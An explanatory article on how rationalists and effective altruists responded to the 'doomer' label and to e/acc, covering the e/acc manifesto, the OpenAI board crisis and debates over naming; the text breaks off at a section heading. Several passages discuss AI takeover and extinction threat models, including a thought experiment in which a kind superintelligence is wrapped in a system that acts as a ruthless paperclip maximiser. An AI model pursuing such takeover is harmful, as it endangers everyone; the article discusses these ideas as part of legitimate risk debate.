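# How rationalists and effective altruists responded to the "doomer" label and to hostility from e/acc

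## Who were the "doomers" and the accelerationists, and what set them against each other?

"AI doomer" is a label, often an insult, for someone who thinks that artificial intelligence may or probably will cause human extinction. It spread in 2023, when ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4 drew newspaper coverage to an old argument about the dangers of AI that had previously been confined to a few online forums. Many of the people called doomers were rationalists or effective altruists, two communities that overlap. Many of the people who used the label against them supported effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a mainly online movement that wants companies to build AI and other technology as fast as they can. The two sides argued largely in posts and comments, where participants gave their opinions and reported what they had seen. Few of them measured anything, and a comment is evidence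 of its writer's opinion rather than a whole community's.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for essays on clear reasoning. Yudkowsky had also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how machines smarter than people could go wrong, and AI risk became one of the forum's main subjects. Members like to put numbers on their beliefs, which led to the term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a LessWrong comment in 2009.

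Effective altruism (EA) took shape around 2011 as an attempt to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members have put money and careers into preventing malaria, improving farm animal welfare and, in one part of the movement, reducing AI risk. They discuss these causes and the movement's own conduct on the EA Forum. Effective altruists were early funders of research into AI's long-term consequences, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes, and some of that money supported people who wrote on LessWrong.

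The rationalist and effective altruist communities share members, employers and donors, but neither is part of the other. A rationalist may give nothing to charity, and an effective altruist can spend a career on malaria without thinking about AI. People outside both communities also fear extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, voiced that fear in 2023 after long careers in the field.

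### The e/acc manifesto

The name e/acc is a jab at EA. The Twitter user Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several readers asked in reply what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes published his name in December 2023.

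An answer to the puzzled readers came that July. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out a chain of short points that begins in physics and ends in politics. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. The mathematics behind it is the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards:

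P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(W / kT)

Here W is the work that the process dissipates, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The ratio grows exponentially with W, so a change that dissipates a lot of energy is very unlikely to reverse. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. In their view, evolution is a special case of this process, and intelligence is a faster one that works by spotting patterns that lead to resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, as a form of intelligence.

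The theorem supports much less than this. It compares the odds of a process with the odds of its reverse. It doesn't give the odds of one future against every other, or show whether a likely future is a good one. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places the idea at the core of e/acc and acknowledges that it has proven "somewhat memetically sticky". Turning the idea into a programme takes a further step, which the manifesto openly describes as "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as following the "will of the universe". A reader of the newsletter responded with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The reader's point was that one can accept the physics and still want the patient to live.

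Jezos and bayeslord base their case for markets on a theorem from biology. R. A. Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a civilisation adapts best when many firms try many different things, and that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variance. They also argue that regulators must steer a chaotic system with crude models and incomplete information, and that a fault at the top of a hierarchy spreads all the way down. When a new technology appears, they would let the free market find its uses, which they call much better than "fear-mongering". From the start, they contrasted this approach with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

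The manifesto also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Beff calls himself a post-humanist. He expects that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and he wants to hasten the move. Critics took this to mean that he would not mind a universe of unfeeling machines. A passage in the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls that accusation false, because he cares about consciousness but not about the human form. The passage identifies a central disagreement over his claim that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them. That claim is a guess about evolution. If it is wrong, the process he wants to speed up could produce the empty universe his critics describe. Even if it is right, it doesn't imply that humans would survive.

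The movements also disagreed about how to use money. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos calling charity "a waste" because, unlike a corporation, it does not sustain itself and grow. He advised people to invest in start-ups, directly rejecting the effective altruist practice of pledging part of one's income to charity.

By July 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Studio Dirt collected jokes from that autumn about the spread of such labels, including a challenge to "name 10 e/acc forks" and a description of the tags as "pronouns for tech people". People could use the tag without holding any view on thermodynamics, and for many it probably meant little more than optimism about technology and impatience with regulators, though this is based on observers' impressions, not a survey. Those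 who did argue about AI risk usually held that the risk of extinction was negligible and that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under government control.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008 people were using it on forums about peak oil, where some members expected society to collapse once oil production fell. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a young man who had stopped trying, one of several mocking "-oomer" characters modelled on "boomer". The word reached a wider public in 2019 through arguments over climate change, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen suggested in The New Yorker that people stop pretending they could avert catastrophe. By the time critics of AI risk arguments took it up, it suggested both a belief in coming disaster and a habit of giving up.

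The "doomer" label covers a wide range of people in the AI debate. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who find extinction by AI plausible enough to justify some sacrifices from people, such as Yudkowsky, who find it highly probable but still think prevention worth trying. A good part of the AI industry holds the milder view. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* spent several paragraphs on the warnings of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was still trying to build the technology he warned about.

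Fortune magazine's headlines give a rough measure of how the word became established. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, put quotation marks around "doomer" when referring to the AI "doomer" movement. In September 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) used the word without them in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, which covered a public warning by the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

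"Decel", short for "decelerationist", was also in use by October 2023. *Don't be a decel*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, defines it as derogatory e/acc slang for someone who wants to slow technological progress. Smith applied it chiefly to opponents of vaccines and solar power, and dismissed the fear of extinction as the screaming of "a few online 'rationalists'". One reader replied that many computer scientists shared the fear, and added: "I agree with you on most kinds of technological progress, but AI is different." That position was common among the people the insult was aimed at, but the word didn't distinguish it from opposition to technological progress in general.

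In July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed both "decel" and "e/acc". It defined a decel neutrally, as someone who believes that progress should be deliberately slowed because new technologies are likely to cause very serious problems. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later stretched the word to cover Donald Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported.

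### From FTX to the OpenAI board

Later debates often refer back to a few events that took place within a single year. On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, and customers lost access to billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business and had said he was making money to give it away. The FTX Future Fund had made grants for AI safety and other causes, and its staff resigned the day before the filing. Platformer wrote that effective altruism's reputation "cratered". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

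The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. Its signatories, among them Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was too little, so he did not sign. A week later he wrote in Time magazine that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

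Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. According to 404 Media's summary, he argued that regulation had demoralised human ingenuity and that the only way forward was to develop and adopt new technology faster, especially AI. He described "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a campaign against technology, and listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints.

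A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. Four directors remained: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* linked two of them to EA. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed EA organisations. Toner had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes.

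The board gave no examples, and others supplied their own explanations. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some of them took this as a sign of a dispute over the speed of AI development. Emmett Shear, whom the board installed as interim chief executive that weekend, denied that it had removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. By then Andreessen was attacking the "doomers" on Twitter. Platformer reports that more than 95 percent of employees threatened to leave, and that Sutskever apologised for his part. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

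In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI released in March 2024 attributes the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that the new chair, Bret Taylor, said the review also concluded that the old board acted in good faith. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence.

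Toner and McCauley did not consider the matter closed. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Toner gave examples in a podcast that May, which is partly transcribed in the EA Forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*. She said Altman had not told the board that ChatGPT was about to launch or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

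The dispute over Altman's firing came up again in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins went to trial. Toner testified that the decision to fire him stemmed partly from an approach by Sutskever, Global News reports, which fits poorly with the idea that the two directors with EA ties had planned it alone. Musk's lawyer cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", according to DW. Altman spoke of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but the case concerned the company's change of structure, not whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

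## Why did people object to being called "doomers", and was there a better word?

The fullest case against the word came from inside the rationalist community. Ruby (2023), in *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, argued that the term was unhelpful on balance and would "cause people to think less clearly". Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, posted the essay there that summer and copied it to the EA Forum. He complained that the label turns a belief into an identity, that outsiders imposed it and often mean it as an insult, and that people disagree about what it means. He also invited disagreement and got a good deal of it from readers.

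### Belief and identity

Ruby started from the programmer and investor Paul Graham's argument that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. A forecast about AI, by contrast, should be based on evidence and dropped if the evidence changes. Ruby worried that once everyone calls someone a "Doomer", their forecast starts to look like a fixed fact about them. Their opponents become "not-Doomers", or "Foomers", after the forum's slang for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Friends tend to hold similar views on AI, so the two groups are easy to identify, and people begin discussing the groups instead of the evidence. Someone whose friends all share a label also has a social reason not to change their mind.

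Ruby admitted that he had added to the pressure himself by showing surprise when someone's p(doom) was not what he expected. A commenter on a later post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, had similarly noticed people with high estimates saying that those with low ones should be ignored, and vice versa. These two people's recollections make it plausible that people were dividing into camps based on their forecasts. But both concern the estimates rather than the word "doomer", so they don't show that the label was to blame.

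One reader blamed social media instead, arguing that tribalism (judging claims by the camp they come from) will appear on sites where people share posts with their followers, whatever words they use, so avoiding "doomer" would have a "negligible effect". That may be right, but it doesn't make the word more accurate or polite. Another reader objected that the complaint applies to almost every label for a group. Ruby answered that rationalists and effective altruists chose their own names, and that those names stand for broad outlooks, whereas "doomer" refers to a narrow prediction that a person might revise next month. The distinction is fair, although it fits a casual forecaster better than someone who has built a career on the prediction.

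### Who used the word, and how

Most of the people called doomers had not chosen the name. Ruby thought it recalled the put-down "OK boomer", and he included screenshots of hostile uses on Twitter. He did not claim that everyone who used the word meant harm, and he understood why people with a character limit wanted a short one.

Some readers wondered why Ruby had posted this on LessWrong, where they had not seen anyone use the word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, replied that people at Open Philanthropy and at Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, used it quite commonly. They often meant no insult and were referring to a real cluster of views. On reflection, Ruby decided he had been writing for these people, colleagues who had picked up the word as it spread but still wanted a productive argument.

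Habryka's report weakens the claim that "doomer" is simply an insult. The usage it describes also adds to the confusion, because people who worked on AI risk called some of their colleagues doomers, while an accelerationist would probably have called all of them that.

One participant said the insiders' version covered a high p(doom), a "fast takeoff" in which AI has little effect on the world until it is already very dangerous, and the expectation that powerful models will be highly rational agents. "AI pessimist" captured only the first, so the participant suggested "MIRI-style pessimist". Others liked this term because it wasn't insulting and allowed for other kinds of pessimists. The exchange somewhat supports Ruby, because people who wanted to name the cluster found a better name within a few comments, though the name only works for listeners who know what MIRI is.

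### Three people, several definitions

When Ruby began writing, he took a doomer to be someone with a p(doom) of 80% or more. He then asked a few people at a party what they meant by the word. Some used it for anyone seriously worried about AI, even if their p(doom) was only 5%, and others meant particular researchers in and around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger. He asked too few people to establish which meaning was most common, but their answers show that the word was used in more than one way.

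Who counts as a doomer depends heavily on the definition. Estimates circulating in March 2023 included 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10–20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 50% for Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (on a slightly different question), and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Of these four, only Yudkowsky is a doomer at the 80% threshold, while everyone except Aaronson is at the 5% threshold.

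Policy views complicate the label further, as an invented example shows. Amira puts p(doom) at 10%, finds that intolerable and wants a worldwide halt to large training runs. Ben puts it at 40% but opposes a halt because he thinks safety tests and more research will do more good. Chloe puts it at 95%. She expects people to surrender control to machines slowly over several decades, with no sudden takeoff, and she thinks a halt would soon collapse.

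| Meaning of "doomer" | Amira (10%) | Ben (40%) | Chloe (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) of 80% or more | No | No | Yes |
| Seriously worried, even at 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shares the MIRI cluster of beliefs | No | No | No |
| Wants AI development halted | Yes | No | No |

Amira is the least pessimistic of the three, but a critic who uses "doomer" to mean someone who wants AI stopped would apply it only to her. Chloe is nearly certain of disaster but still falls outside the MIRI cluster.

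In 2024, Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed terms to distinguish such people. He suggested "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of about 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher, with separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI. Amira would be wary, Ben alarmed and Chloe grim. The scheme is clear, but it did not catch on.

### The trouble with "pessimist"

Ruby preferred a plain description, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". He accepted that this was longer but thought the length might be an advantage, since it would discourage discussing people when it would be better to discuss ideas. For anyone who needed a short name, he suggested "AI pessimist" for those who think bad outcomes are quite likely and "AI concerned" for those who think they are likely enough to worry about.

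A commenter pointed out that "AI pessimist" would also cover Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two researchers known for criticising the harms and limits of language models. Both are pessimistic about AI but scathing about the fear of extinction. The same is true of many other critics. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, objects to a framing that puts superintelligence above democratic governance and corporate accountability. The newsletter Internet of Bugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, sorts the debate into Accelerationists, Doomers, Cheerleaders and Skeptics. Its writer sides with the Skeptics, arguing that AI is already harming people through disinformation and faulty facial recognition, among other things. Calling all of these people pessimists would group Yudkowsky with some of his harshest opponents.

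"Pessimist" can also imply a mistake. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls arguing in 2017 that optimism and pessimism are both biases. In that sense, someone who weighs the evidence correctly and estimates a 40% risk isn't a pessimist. Häggström also notes that "techno-pessimism" sometimes means the belief that technology will advance slowly, which is nearly the opposite of what most people called doomers expect.

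"Optimist" is no clearer. One LessWrong commenter counted as an optimist because they thought a treaty against superintelligence was achievable, and pointed out that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, and welcome it, are optimists too. When a group of researchers began to call themselves "AI optimists", another commenter argued that rationalists and effective altruists were pessimistic about AI, and that this would be true even if they declined to adopt pessimism as an identity.

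### "AI safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The most awkward reply to Ruby came from a critic who asked what other name to use. The critic wrote that the movement used to call itself the AI safety or AI alignment community, until Yudkowsky led a campaign to replace those names with "AI notkilleveryoneism". Few people had adopted the new name, and Ruby's post did not mention it. The critic argued that the public will find some name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme. The critic preferred being rude to being inaccurate, but promised to switch if the movement agreed on a better name.

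Yudkowsky's own writing supports part of this account. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that the "whole field calling itself 'AI Safety'" was not being remotely productive. He also set a low bar for "alignment". He would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he added that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". "Notkilleveryoneism" is a name for that standard. A commenter under Ruby's post quoted him as saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics" associated with the academic left. Another reader thought he was wrong, since people usually called those topics AI ethics.

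His institute did use the new word in March 2023, when it introduced a technical post as being about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the old term in brackets (MIRI, 2023). The name is awkward to say, and it commits its user to the strong prediction that AI would kill everyone. Some people who fear that AI will take control are not confident that it would kill literally everyone, and a LessWrong commenter asked them to avoid the term for that reason. The name also sounds silly, but that alone need not have stopped people from adopting it. In a discussion of whether joke names can work, an EA Forum commenter listed "Brexit" and "YIMBY" among those that people came to take seriously.

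Yudkowsky was less direct about "doomer" than Ruby was. In early 2023 the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless told him that some listeners had dismissed his warnings as "Doomerism", the latest in a long line of failed apocalypses. His answer, in the *Transcript* of that follow-up session, contains no complaint about the word. He said that a person who knows nothing about nuclear weapons or AI, except that somebody predicted each would destroy the world, can do no better than Laplace's rule of succession. That rule estimates the probability that an event will happen next time from how often it has happened before:

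P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event occurred. With one past case and no destroyed world, the estimate is 1/3. Yudkowsky argued that a person can improve on this estimate only by learning how the weapons and the AI systems work, not "by psychoanalyzing the people talking about it". Ruby had a similar worry about people who discuss the speaker instead of the evidence, but Yudkowsky's point applies to any such dismissal, whatever label people use.

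Yudkowsky objected much more openly to p(doom). In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that the number had become "some sort of weird astrological sign". He argued that two people with the same figure may picture the danger very differently, and that a useful figure would depend on what humanity does next. He preferred to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters thought this question was no better. One asked whose policy he meant, another pointed out that policies reduce risk by degrees, and a third thought it reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover.

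*Stop talking about p(doom)* describes p(doom) as a shibboleth of one subculture and an easy target for everyone else, whose "pithy derogatory terms like 'doomer'" will beat complicated arguments. If so, the community helped give its critics the insult, since its members had been asking one another about doom for years.

### Preppers and proud doomers

Nevin Freeman went through the alternatives to "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper". One LessWrong reader was unconvinced. Another thought it was an improvement on "doomer" but slightly preferred "AI strategist", and also considered "risk mitigator". But "prepper" already means someone who stockpiles food for the collapse of society, an image Freeman was presumably trying to get away from. The AI Prepper, a newsletter that started in 2026, opens with anxious posts from technology insiders, one of which advises people to learn to forage and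 stock up on supplies.

Another option was to reclaim the word. Ruby gave the example of "Rats", short for rationalists, which may have begun as a jibe and no longer bothers many people. He thought "doomer" might also lose its sting, but it would still be an identity, and someone proud of being a doomer has as much reason to avoid changing her mind as someone who resents the label. Some people have embraced the vocabulary anyway. Liron Shapira hosts a show called *Doom Debates*. He also put his own estimate in the title of *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, where he cheerfully describes how he got "Yudkowsky-pilled" in college. That makes it harder for opponents to use the word as a jab at Shapira, but it doesn't give them permission to use it for people who dislike it.

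### Calling the other side "deniers"

One of Ruby's readers imagined critics responding to his post with "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When another asked whether anyone had really done that, the first remembered a single meme that had angered the Twitter commentator Alexandros Marinos, but could not find it again. The exchange is only weak evidence that critics used "doomer" in retaliation.

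LessWrong users discussed "denier" in a thread where they looked for a counterpart to "doomer" with "exactly the same level of implied respect". Other suggestions included "Doers", which the economist Tyler Cowen had used in an email, "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs". A supporter of "deniers" argued that anyone who had heard the standard arguments and still rejected the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 was being irrational, much like someone who rejects climate science.

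An opponent of the label agreed with the statement but not with the comparison. Climate science rests on an enormous body of measurements, whereas this commenter guessed that the evidence on AI catastrophe amounted to "maybe 100 data points". With so little to go on, people's conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions they start with. Another commenter added that climate deniers dispute whether the change is happening at all, while AI enthusiasts agree that a great change is coming and are pleased about it. (A reply noted that some opponents of climate policy also welcome extra carbon dioxide, because it helps plants grow.)

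The argument from evidence is the better of the two. "Denier" implies the matter is settled, and Ruby himself had written that reasonable people could "disagree a lot" about p(doom). Someone who objects to "doomer" because it shuts down argument can hardly defend "denier". "AI risk skeptic", which another commenter had seen in a paper, describes the same people without accusing them of denial.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

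Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, defended the word "doomers" at greater length. He regretted the offence but knew of no other clear, short name. He wrote that people with smaller concerns had taken over "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", and that "notkilleveryoneism" had failed to catch on among the people it was meant for. He acknowledged that opponents had coined "doomers", and reported that some of the people it described had adopted it for lack of an alternative.

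*Alignment and safety part one*, a 2026 history by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, gives a different account of how the older name lost its meaning. It says that around 2015, people worried about extinction broadened "AI safety" themselves to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, in the hope of making their field look legitimate. By this account, they were at least as responsible for the change as anyone else. It also reports that "AI safety" has since returned as shorthand for work on extinction risk, which weakens Landau-Taylor's claim that critics have no other term to use.

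Some critics avoid the word "doomer". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered people who had told them that their work would destroy the world, yet still called their opponents "the AI safety community". Other critics use the word and the diagnosis it implies. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot outlines the "AI Doomer Scenario" and interprets it as a new form of an ancient religious anxiety, more useful to students of repressed fears than to policymakers. Yudkowsky's reply to the Bankless listeners would apply here too, since a warning can resemble an old prophecy and still be correct.

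LessWrong readers disagreed over Landau-Taylor's essay, and some objected to his use of a single label. One thought that treating the "doomers" as one movement made it easy to mock them for lacking a single plan. Another said that most of the policy organisations the essay discussed were not working towards a pause, but wanted things like transparency from developers and more safety research. Ruby's party guests had been similarly confused over the meaning of a word, but here the confusion affected an argument about what organisations were trying to do.

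According to *Alignment and safety part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests conflated the politer name, "AI safety", with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction. Some of the field responded by rebranding itself as "AI security". The critic who had asked Ruby for a replacement made a similar prediction in 2023, saying that "AI pessimist" would lose its meaning too if it became popular.

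The opinions that once got people called "doomers" have since spread. In mid-2026, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in AI development and that Altman and Musk had supported him. If "doomer" means someone who wants AI slowed down, the label now also applies to the heads of companies building AI.

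## Should accelerationists be debated, bargained with or ignored?

In 2023 a psychologist wrote on the EA Forum that a "smallish group" of e/acc supporters strongly influenced the Twitter debate about extinction, and asked for the best serious critiques of the movement. Readers suggested a short set of arguments by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a LessWrong page on how complex human values are. One reader replied that effective altruists should spend less time on e/acc.

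### Ignoring them

This reader found e/acc's arguments unusually bad, suspected its supporters of motivated reasoning, and did not think the group was powerful or persuasive. Another reader had leaned the same way until the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of Y Combinator began to identify as e/acc. The second reader wrote that staying silent might slow the movement's growth but might also lose people whom a good counter-argument would have reached.

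Executives could adopt the e/acc tag without accepting the manifesto. The two readers may also have disagreed less than it seems, because the first was talking only about e/acc and thought it important to engage with other people who wanted faster AI. On that view, an effective altruist could argue with a venture capitalist about regulation without debating e/acc's claims about thermodynamics.

Another commenter had listened to Beff Jezos and his allies in live audio discussions on Twitter. They repeated the manifesto's argument from the will of the universe. When someone objected that this doesn't make a goal good, they replied that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That reply doesn't answer the objection, since something inevitable can still be bad. It also undercuts their programme, because nobody needs to accelerate something that will happen anyway.

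### Answering a stronger argument

A 2024 EA Forum essay described e/acc as a coalition of the "very naïve" and the "basically evil", and refused to argue with anyone who would be content for AI to kill everyone. To engage with the others, it built two arguments from points that e/acc supporters usually make separately.

The first argument is that technology and growth have improved almost every measure of human welfare over the past few centuries, so anyone who thinks AI will be different should produce specific evidence. But the case for AI risk consists largely of abstract reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist yet, which isn't the kind of evidence that an exception seems to need.

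The essayist answers that AI also belongs to a less encouraging pattern, in which less capable groups have often done badly after meeting more capable ones, as colonised peoples and farmed animals did. Animals that regained some freedom depended entirely on human mercy. This record is messier than that of technology in general, but the essayist thinks it is closer to what would happen if people built something smarter than themselves.

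Another objection is that most possible arrangements of the world would not support human life, so a technology that can change the world a great deal has to be aimed very accurately. Past benefits also don't offset a large enough mistake. Cheap nuclear power is worth a lot, but nobody would be left to use it after a global nuclear war.

The second argument is that humanity needs superintelligence to survive its other dangers. Sam Altman tweeted that without AI we would just be waiting for an asteroid. Critics mocked him because an asteroid strike is so unlikely that people could spend thousands of years building AI carefully. The essayist still thought Altman had a point, because human inventions create much larger risks than asteroids do, and a friendly superintelligence might be the best defence against those risks.

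A simple inequality shows what this argument needs. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, would remove all other extinction risks, which together run at r per year. Building it t years sooner avoids a risk of roughly r × t. If the hurry raises the probability that AI itself causes extinction by Δ, then acceleration improves the odds of survival only when

r × t > Δ

In an invented example, other risks come to 0.1% a year, so getting superintelligence five years early avoids about half a percentage point of risk. If the rush raises the risk from AI from 10% to 12%, it adds two percentage points, four times as much as it avoids.

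The essayist looked for a danger big enough to reverse this result within about 15 years, their estimate of the time left until human-level AI. Climate change seemed unlikely to cause extinction within fifty years. The world had already lived with nuclear weapons for at least three times as long as those 15 years, through worse tensions and with poorer monitoring. Only engineered viruses seemed comparable, such as one as deadly as rabies and as contagious as rotavirus. But AI progress would also help people design such viruses, and the essayist concluded that acceleration would still add more risk than it removed. Accelerationists who wanted to change the essayist's mind were told to work on this point.

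That invitation is useful because it shows opponents what evidence would matter. But few accelerationists had made the argument. By the essayist's own account, they mostly tended not to worry about new technologies at all, so they were unlikely to defend AI by emphasizing the dangers of biotechnology.

### Asking them what they want

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, wanted the accelerationists to speak for themselves. His December 2023 post on Beff Jezos appeared just after Forbes had identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon by running voice-recognition software on his podcast appearances. Forbes said the public had an interest in knowing who Jezos was as his influence grew, and that naming the person behind a prominent account was not "doxxing", the hostile exposure of someone's private details.

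Mowshowitz condemned Forbes's exposure of Verdon's identity as doxxing, even though he thought Verdon's policies were likely to kill everyone. He said he had not seen anyone defend Forbes. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose own full name a newspaper had published against his wishes, promised in *Open Thread 305* not to link to Forbes for at least a year and never to give its journalists an interview. He wrote that he often complained about accelerationists failing to answer their critics, but that they were "still doing better than the media". Verdon accepted the exposure cheerfully and used the attention to promote his start-up.

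Mowshowitz defended Verdon's right to a pseudonym partly because he wanted Verdon to keep talking. He believed that Verdon openly accepted human extinction as a consequence of progress, and that most people would recoil if they heard him say so. He did not think e/acc supporters in general held this view. Citing surveys, he estimated that "perhaps roughly 15%" of those willing to display the label on Twitter did. His wording suggests the figure is loose, and people who answer surveys about a Twitter label are not a random sample. Still, if it is even roughly right, it would be a mistake to assume that someone who displays the label accepts human extinction.

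The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Verdon, who refused and accused Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. Verdon then turned down a second offer, to stream the debate live without a moderator. According to Mowshowitz, he had earlier backed out of a debate with Hendrycks.

Yudkowsky doubted that there was anything to debate. In a note that Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that he and Verdon didn't seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes, only about whether the resulting future would be terrible or good. They would have a factual dispute if, for example, an accelerationist predicted that AIs built on almost any design "will care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves", and promised to back off if this turned out to be false.

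One LessWrong reader responded that, with caveats, this was pretty much what they believed. The reader rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Another reader tried to show that rejecting it doesn't make anyone safe:

1. Assume that every superintelligent mind is kind, and put one inside a simulation.
2. At each moment, ask it to predict what an imaginary AI that only wanted paperclips would do in the real world's current situation.
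3. Have a machine outside the simulation carry out the prediction, then wipe the kind mind's memory and repeat.

The whole system now behaves like a ruthless paperclip maker, although the only intelligent mind in it is kind. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous superintelligence is impossible. It doesn't answer a third reader's weaker claim that such systems are unlikely to arise. Answering that would require evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals. So there was something to debate with at least some accelerationists.

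Other readers thought Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky had misread Verdon. One complained of "incuriosity" because the post spent so long on what Yudkowsky thought Verdon believed. The same reader quoted the manifesto's passages on spreading consciousness to the stars. Another passed on a friend's view that e/acc is a philosophy of "alignment by default". According to the friend, Verdon expects markets to keep AI on a good course, because killing everyone would destroy an enormous amount of value. He would also be glad for conscious machines to outlive humanity if an asteroid struck, which the friend's account distinguishes from wanting them to replace it.

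If the friend is right, the disagreement is largely over the factual question of whether competition would protect people with nothing useful left to sell. A sceptical reader replied that Verdon obscured his views with so much irony and technical language that the text could be read in many ways. Both points are reasons to ask Verdon directly what he believes.

### The debate with Connor Leahy

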